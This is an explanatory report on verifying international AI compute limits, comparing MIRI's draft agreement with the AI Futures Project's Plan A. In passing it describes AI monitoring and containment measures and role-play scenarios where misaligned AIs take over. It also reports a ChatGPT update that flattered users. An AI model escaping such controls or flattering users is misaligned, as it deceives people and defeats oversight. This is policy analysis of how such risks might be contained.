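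probability of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1 per cent of jobs break the rule, a verifier who re-runs 3,000 jobs chosen at random will find at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent. The total number of jobs hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. In a data centre that runs a million equal jobs, 3,000 checks repeat only 0.3 per cent of the work. But if only 0.01 per cent of jobs break the rule, the probability falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier needs 30,000 checks to reach 95 per cent again.

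The formula assumes that the company cannot predict the sample, that the list of jobs is complete, and that a re-run always exposes a violation. If re-running a violating job exposed the violation only half the time, 3,000 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of success. Baker and colleagues say that a company might be able to fake records that pass a simple re-run, and that researchers still need to develop tests for such fakes.

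The same model can also give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes how the results are rounded. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that software that removes this variation reduces speed by about 5 per cent.

Secrecy may be the harder problem, because a company will not want its models and its customers' messages on a rival government's computers, and that government will not trust a re-run of the computation on the company's own machines. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides help secure. The verifier would supply the chips, and the company would control what information leaves the cluster. With leaks limited to 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but copying a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80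 seconds.

**Cryptographic proofs** could avoid this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a particular computation produced a particular result without revealing the model's weights. In a test on very small models, making the proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation, but a company could prove only a random sample of its work. At that rate, a company that devoted 0.1 per cent of its computing to proofs could cover one token in a billion, and it would have about a 95 per cent chance of being caught if it faked three billion tokens. Longer inputs would increase the computing needed for proofs, perhaps ten-thousandfold, though researchers disagree about whether this is avoidable. Mistakes in some earlier proof systems also let people prove false statements.

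None of these checks on individual jobs shows that the list of jobs is complete. To test that, Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the chip time that the declared jobs should have taken and comparing it with the time the chips were running, which electricity meters can record. But the verifier has to guess how efficiently the chips worked. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 100 days, and the verifier assumes they reach 40 per cent of peak speed when they really reach 44 per cent. About 91,000 chips could then do all the declared work, leaving 9,000 that could do more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared training, three times the European threshold. The verifier could assume a higher efficiency to be safe, but then honest companies with slower software would seem to have spare chip time.

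Chips with built-in monitoring would in principle give the most exact information, but their security is doubtful. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. Hardware flaws are often impossible to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

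Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about separate sensors and recording devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips, but many of these do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Plan A's supporters expect the necessary monitoring technology to take one or two years. That seems optimistic for equipment that would have to withstand a major power's intelligence service, though inspectors could order a company to switch off any chips they could not check.

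### Training spread over many places

Distributed training makes both searching for large sites and limiting data flow less effective. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups only occasionally exchange a compressed summary of their changes. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained as about 20 such copies. The groups exchanged data every 30 steps and compressed it 146-fold, which together reduced the traffic more than 4,000-fold.

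So far these runs are small. The largest successful one reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Astral Codex Ten. A thousandth of the largest known training run is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, a small model. The largest successful run still used dedicated AI chips, but in different places.

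This record is weak evidence about what a government could do. The companies with the most chips can build enormous single sites, so they have had little reason to attempt a frontier run over slow links. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on large training runs to change that, since anyone who broke it would want to avoid a conspicuous site. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor data centres as small as about 5,000 chips. The number of sites to inspect would then grow from hundreds to thousands.

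Phones and home computers are less of a worry because they have little memory and slow connections. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist so many in secret. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine checks that focus on AI chips, but they think it would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

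At current growth rates, the computing power of consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s, which is slow compared with AI chips. Better training methods matter more. If they keep cutting the computing needed to train a given model threefold each year, a model that takes 5 to 10 per cent of today's devices would take 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of them in five years. It would no longer be a frontier model by then, but it would be as capable as it is now. It is much easier to imagine someone enlisting one device in every few thousand unnoticed than one in ten.

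## Proposals for international limits on computing

No governments have agreed to cap compute, but two groups have published detailed designs for an international limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop all large training runs, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to let AI advance slowly under joint supervision. Both designs assume that inspectors can find nearly all the world's AI chips and monitor their use. Both groups believe that superintelligence may arrive soon and could kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. Someone who rejects that belief has little reason to accept the burdens of either plan.

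### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than about 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would not affect ordinary computer owners.

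These limits are very low by current standards. The ban begins at a tenth of the compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and a five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With approval, a company could train a model like Llama 3 8B, but not one like DeepSeek-V3. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day. They would pass the lower limit in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper one. An unmonitored group could therefore do some unapproved training, but not a large run. This assumes today's training methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, the same 16 chips could train a model in about a week that would take 10^24 FLOP today.

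For this reason, the draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but they think a limit on training would otherwise last only a few years. Progress could also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and a completely different kind of AI might need far less.

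The ban would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

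The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that other powerful states could join. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. They could respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans, then with stronger measures to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues want worldwide enforcement because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

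They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their proposal and that it may rely too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. They also worry that, because the proposal leaves the chips in existence, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and their factories could force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding them, but people would lose the benefits of current AI.

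Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments will have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive measures. The agreement therefore becomes less adequate with each new generation of models.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a story with technical supplements about the years to 2040. In its launch post, the group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040.

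*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* proposes that chip factories, their customers and data centres register with a government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would need to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government stop the chips from running.

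Existing companies would still train the models, but in licensed data centres that the rival country could audit. The two governments would set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same time and rate. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the governments would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

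The plan does not assume that these AIs are trustworthy. Guards would search people entering and leaving the data centres for storage devices, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour.

After 2030 the two countries would ban new open-weight models. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

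*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives his project's estimate of a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like its plan happens. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

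The project also ran about a hundred role-playing exercises. In about ten, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. Those went better on average, but some still ended badly. In about two, players limited compute without opening up research and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and AIs with unintended goals took over. Role-playing is poor evidence of what governments would do, but it shows where people who know the plan well expect it to fail.

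### Halting or pacing

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Slow progress, with superintelligence around 2040 |
| Main limit | No training runs above 10^24 FLOP | A ceiling on capability that rises over time |
| AI research | Bans research towards superintelligence | Requires companies to publish research |
| Chips | No more than about 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Nearly all chips in licensed sites that the rival can audit |
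| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Either side can destroy the other's newer chips |

Plan A rejects a complete halt mainly on the grounds that it would collapse. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan and wrote *Introducing Plan A*, notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. Kokotajlo adds that a hidden project would eventually overtake a world that had stopped developing AI, whereas open projects that kept advancing could stay ahead of it. He also wants AI's medical and economic benefits, but says he might support a halt if it proved more feasible and stable than Plan A.

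MIRI's researchers doubt that AIs as capable as human experts could solve alignment. Scher and colleagues argue that such AIs might be too weak or might not be trustworthy, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous. MIRI's Nate Soares also expects people and AIs working together to settle on wrong answers, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt.

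The choice depends partly on whether an agreement could last for decades and on how hard alignment is. The START treaties suggest that rivals can keep to limits for a long time. But those treaties did not require either side to give up a technology that could double its economy every year, as Plan A predicts AI will do.

The two groups also disagree about research. In Plan A, publishing research lets outsiders notice unsafe methods and weaker companies catch up, so nobody gains an overwhelming lead. Publishing would also help any hidden project, so the plan tries to hold back new algorithms and get most of its progress from adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy.

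One reader of the launch post objected that researchers might still publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. He proposed letting only researchers with a security clearance see advanced work, and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

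Once such an algorithm existed, a limit on chips would be ineffective whether the algorithm was kept secret or published. MIRI's ban is meant to prevent its discovery, which is more direct, but governments would have to police ideas, which are much harder to detect than chips.

### Inspection and secrets

An inspection that reassures a rival can also expose secrets to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating but not so much that they threaten the inspected state's security. If no level of inspection does both, states keep arming even though they would save money by stopping together. Coe and Vaynman, who wrote the paper, find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

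An inspector who checks what a data centre is training could learn how the company trains its models or how to sabotage the building. Plan A removes much of the first risk by making companies publish their methods, but the leading country then gives up part of its advantage. Some critics quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubt that any deal could satisfy both sides, because China would not agree to stay behind and the United States would insist on staying ahead.

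Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. States would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They should also set up an inspection system early, even if it is incomplete, with powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

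Nuclear inspectors have checked weapons without seeing their designs and have looked for undeclared sites. Under the New START treaty, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret during the 1980s while international inspectors visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, governments gave inspectors wider powers to look beyond declared sites.

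The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A nuclear bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1945, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. No instrument can show that an AI is about to escape control the way radar can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that threats of retaliation work less well when the warning comes from experts who may disagree.

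Another difference makes agreement on AI easier. Kokotajlo points out that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm it by accident, while he thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their owners. A government that shares his view has a selfish reason to comply with an agreement.

### The incentive to cheat

Even with good inspections, a state might gain most if everyone else stopped and it secretly continued. Koonin argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that states gain by defecting in this way. Suppose that success would be worth G to the cheat, that getting caught would cost it L, and that p is the probability that others catch it in time. On average, cheating pays if

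(1 − p) × G > p × L, or equivalently p < G ÷ (G + L)

If the prize for cheating is worth ten times the penalty, inspectors can deter it only if they have a better than 91 per cent chance of catching it. A government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world might value the prize so highly that almost no penalty would deter it. But a government that expects to lose control of superintelligence would not cheat even without inspectors, because it would expect cheating to leave it worse off. Both plans therefore depend on what leaders believe about AI as well as on inspections.

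Plan A tries to make cheating slow and costly. It calculates that a project using hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the agreement broke down, either side could use built-in switches to disable chips installed since the deal. Countries might also put new data centres where rivals could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would also prevent a sudden race using all the chips accumulated under the agreement.

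Kokotajlo admits that negotiations could fail over who gets the power to destroy what. In about four of the project's hundred exercises, the players agreed to stop AI development, but the United States, China or both kept a secret project.

China might not want an agreement at all. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other industries. A confident, rising China might not believe it needs such an intrusive agreement to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so a Chinese advance could make the United States keener on one. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since slowing American progress would slow China's too.

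### Deciding when to raise the ceiling

Plan A says much more about how governments would watch each other than about how they would decide what to allow. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AIs keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, yell and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

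*Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A "only half of a deal" because each country would give a rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing how they would settle disagreements. Countries normally sign agreements so that rules replace contests between them, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes is supposed to do. Under Plan A, a country that depended less on AI chips might even gain by destroying everyone's. The countries may also struggle to agree on a procedure for settling disputes, because neither would want to give a third party the deciding vote.

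Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He thinks that open research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement even if governments handled each dispute as it arose. He may be right, but governments would probably want to know the procedure before they signed.

Disagreements between the United States and China would also hamper MIRI's draft, but a deadlock would do less damage because the draft's training limit is fixed and monitored training runs may use only approved methods. A new method stays forbidden unless the members agree to allow it, whereas in Plan A's episode the method might spread while the leaders argued.

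### Surveillance and concentration of power

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He says they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the American constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He considers runaway AI a smaller danger than China's oppression of millions today or the ideologies that killed tens of millions in the 20th century. He favours outside safety audits, but wants power to remain divided among companies and governments that can check one another.

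*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that, under Plan A, inspectors would have devices on data-centre cables that could give governments access to nearly everything people ask an AI. Plan A would protect some consumers by having services delete their conversations, but it caps fully protected use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Up to 100 million H100-equivalents would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, a government with this access could watch almost all of society.

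Without new open-weight models, a company could not avoid this by running an up-to-date model on its own computers. The plan also has elaborate ways to stop countries from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to stop them from reading private conversations.

Alexander answers the general charge of dictatorship by comparing chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs must register, allow inspections and guard against theft. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors can check. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most other people hardly notice the rules.

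He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that chipmaking would go from being about as regulated as the average industry to being more heavily regulated than 95 per cent of industries. He also points out that the January 2026 export rule already requires customer checks and laboratory tests of chips, and says he has not seen Plan A's critics object to it.

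The comparison is convincing for registering factories, buyers and chips. It does little to justify access to conversations, because a pharmacy's records show who bought a drug but not what the buyer discussed with a doctor. Alexander notes that OpenAI's staff already review some alarming conversations and debate whether to tell the police. But the company decides which ones to report, whereas a device on the cable could let a government read conversations without asking the company.

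A limit on chips may not require giving inspectors access to customers' conversations. Kokotajlo said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it protected far more conversations and allowed open-weight models. Limits on data flow between racks could also hinder training without showing inspectors what customers write.

Governments might also misuse the power to decide who may build AI. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would make dictatorship less likely, because the greatest danger is one leader or company with an army of superintelligences that nobody can match. Slow progress would give others time to catch up, and published research would make it harder to train an AI that secretly served its maker.

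Alexander is less sure, since a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models but leave out the duty to publish research. One commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued more generally that every plan for sharing power has a similar version that keeps power with those in charge, who have good reason to choose it. Kokotajlo replied that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would still be far better than a single dictator. In one exercise, the players solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

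Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observes that a switch that stops everyone's computing concentrates less power than one that lets its owner cut off opponents. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction is closer to the first kind, while a government's power to license data centres is closer to the second, because the government could license one company and refuse another.

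Buterin also notes that the disagreement between Plan A's supporters and critics is mostly about whether superintelligence is coming. He suggests that the two sides should agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that people have rushed past many supposed red lines before. Waiting would also make a limit on chips harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more chips to find and developers would need fewer of them to build a dangerous model.

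### Limiting capability itself

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting AI's capability instead of its compute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets and to have safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned.

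A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next piece of text)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37 per cent. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent. Pachocki proposes that companies not cross a first limit until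 their monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

A limit based on a model's loss would not weaken as algorithms improved, because a model that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still count as equally capable. Developers can also measure the loss during training and stop in time. But outsiders can't determine it from satellite images or sales records, and neither OpenAI essay names anyone outside the companies who would check it.

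Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' figures are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. A company whose code was more repetitive would get a lower loss from an equally good model. A shared public test would make the figures comparable, but developers could train on the answers.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which improves models in ways that perplexity largely doesn't measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, but o1 scores much higher on Anthropic's index of capability. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which rules the industry adopts, but the difference in scores is a serious problem for any limit based on perplexity alone.

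Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators at the companies. They could check the loss and also test finished models, which would cover the gains from reinforcement learning. However, they could examine only developers that let them in. Governments would still need to know who had many chips in order to find the others.

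## Whether advanced AI needs contact with the public

A ban on public releases would restrain AI developers only if they need the public for something. They might need to learn from users, to fund their chips with users' payments, or to have their models widely used before those models can have large effects. Each possibility needs a separate test, because a company could depend on its customers' money without needing to learn from their conversations.

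### Learning from users

Pre-training uses text that people have already written, so it needs no contact with the finished model's users. Users matter more in the later stages of training, when developers turn real requests into practice material, train on some conversations, and collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Ratings often enter training through a second model, called a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to score answers so that

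probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted probability is 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce answers with higher scores.

This method can work with few people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made GPT-3 follow instructions using about 40 contractors and fewer than 80,000 requests, most of them from customers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI had to start without customers' requests, so it asked the contractors to write some.

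More feedback from users does not always improve a model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The leading companies also do not train on much of their customers' data. OpenAI and Anthropic let consumers keep their conversations out of training, and by default neither trains on business customers' data.

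A developer can train an AI in some skills without human ratings, because a program can check the answer to a mathematical problem, run tests on code or work out who won a game. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes an experimental version that learned to reason using only automatic checks of its answers and their format. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But DeepSeek had already trained the underlying model on an enormous amount of human writing.

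David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect future AI systems to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience instead of human text, with rewards based on measurements of the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human text can't contain discoveries that people have not yet made, and that developers have used up most of the best text or soon will. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

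People would still play a part in this kind of learning. In Silver and Sutton's examples, a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, a tutor from exam results, and a cooking assistant from whether somebody liked the cake. An AI that learned these skills from experience might need more contact with the public than today's chatbots do.

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by a model, or have one model play the user while another responds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models lose the rarer patterns in the original data when each is trained on the raw output of the one before. Developers can largely avoid this by keeping the human text in the training data and discarding generated examples that fail a check. This works best in mathematics and programming, where the checks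 are reliable.

No program can reliably check whether someone negotiated well or gave good career advice. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that gains on tasks with checkable answers might not carry over to messier ones. If they don't, a developer cut off from the public would have to rely on contractors, selected customers and its own staff for data. That would give it a narrower view of what people want, though not necessarily too little data. If 4,000 employees each made 20 requests a day, the company would collect about as many in one day as OpenAI used in the whole GPT-3 project.

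According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the complex systems researcher Francis Heylighen argues that a stand-alone computer is exceedingly unlikely to become superintelligent, because a society of many minds always outmatches an individual one. He thinks superintelligence will come from improving the "global brain", the collective intelligence of everyone on Earth. If he is right, a developer working in isolation would be very unlikely to build it.

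Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that a powerful AI need not be a single computer. It could run in many places, and copies that communicated perfectly might be better understood as parts of one mind than as separate individuals. Enough AIs could also form their own society. An AI might become most of the global brain and then act against the wishes of the people in it.

The reply seems right about what a developer could do today, since a company with a million chips can run many copies of a model and divide a problem among them. Heylighen's argument is more convincing about where the models got their knowledge, because pre-training uses text written by an enormous number of people. But developers already have that text, so a government can no longer withhold it.

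### Paying for the chips

Customers' money is harder to replace than their conversations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so its customers covered about 97 per cent of them.

Revenue also pays for growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) argues that more revenue gives companies more money for compute, which leads to better models and more revenue. He calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth of 47 per cent in the third quarter would amount to 4.7-fold over a year, only a little faster than the fourfold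 yearly growth in its compute spending.

Investors can cover a shortfall between an AI company's revenue and its costs for a while. In 2025 OpenAI's bill for rented compute exceeded its revenue, which press reports put at about $13 billion. SoftBank and other investors provided $40 billion in a funding round that year, but they were backing a company with hundreds of millions of users and a good prospect of future income.

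Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how long a developer could continue with no customers at all. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If L is this reserve, C is the third quarter's cost, and costs grow by a factor of g each quarter, the money lasts for n quarters, where

L = C × (g + g² + … + gⁿ)

If costs stay constant (g = 1), this is L ÷ C. The table also shows what happens if all costs grow fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has. The lower starting cost excludes $2 billion of non-cash charges and roughly $3 billion for serving customers.

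| Cost in the third quarter of 2026 | Costs stay level | Costs grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $17.5 billion | 25 months | 11 months |
| $12.5 billion | 35 months | 13 months |

Anthropic could therefore continue for about one to three years if its lenders kept the credit available. Its net losses look much more alarming, partly because they include a large charge that used no cash. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in the company's first stock-market filing, and Anthropic lost a further $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of the third-quarter loss was the non-cash charge, which accounted for the rising value of notes that their holders can convert into shares.

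A ban on sales would hurt Anthropic's plans for growth much sooner. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, six times its reserves, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Suppliers and investors would have little reason to wait three years if they thought the ban would last.

The effect would also depend on which customers a ban covered. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay per token, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Heavy token users tend to be businesses and software developers, so Anthropic could probably keep much of its income by selling only to selected firms. OpenAI relies more on consumer subscriptions, so it would find this harder.

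A few developers try to do without customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, describes its plan as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, which would cover Anthropic's current operating expenses for 16 days. Investors will evidently fund years of research by a small company with no product, but nobody has shown that they would fund a frontier developer's data centres without a product.

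Google and Meta need AI customers less because their other businesses support them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mainly from advertising. That income depends on people using its search engine and YouTube, which they can do without access to its most advanced model.

A government could pay for the development of advanced AI out of taxes. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute, less than 5 per cent of what the United States spends on defence. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2009 that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of American economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, three times Anthropic's compute spending. China could also afford a large programme, though export controls would make it harder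 to buy the chips.

### Effects without outside users

Some effects of AI require many users. For example, an AI tutor can't improve a country's education until schools there adopt it. But a scientific discovery can matter as soon as one person has it.

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The conjecture said that any space with the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions, and they are smoothly equivalent if such a map is also smooth in both directions. The function y = x³ meets only the first condition, because its inverse is continuous but infinitely steep at zero. The model constructed a space that has the same topology as the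 sphere but is not smoothly equivalent to it.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted a proof of the central result. OpenAI has not named the model behind the proof, but mathematicians can use the result without using the model. A group that found a new way to attack computer systems could also share it without releasing the AI that discovered it.

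Faster AI research doesn't require contact with the public either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

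The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and it fell to 1.4-fold when the analysis included other companies' models. If a company works at a times its old pace for t months, it gains

extra progress = (a − 1) × t

In a year, Anthropic would make 12 extra months of progress at twice the old pace, about five at 1.4 times, and just over one at 1.1 times. The estimate comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic may have gained less on work that is harder to judge.

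Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Other evidence is mixed. IFP describes a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the researchers by 23 per cent. But IFP also reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August. A speed-up inside a company might take some months to appear in models that outsiders can test.

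Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said in its stock-market filing that it had crossed it, because of what it expected from future models.

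This acceleration did not necessarily make the existing models dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

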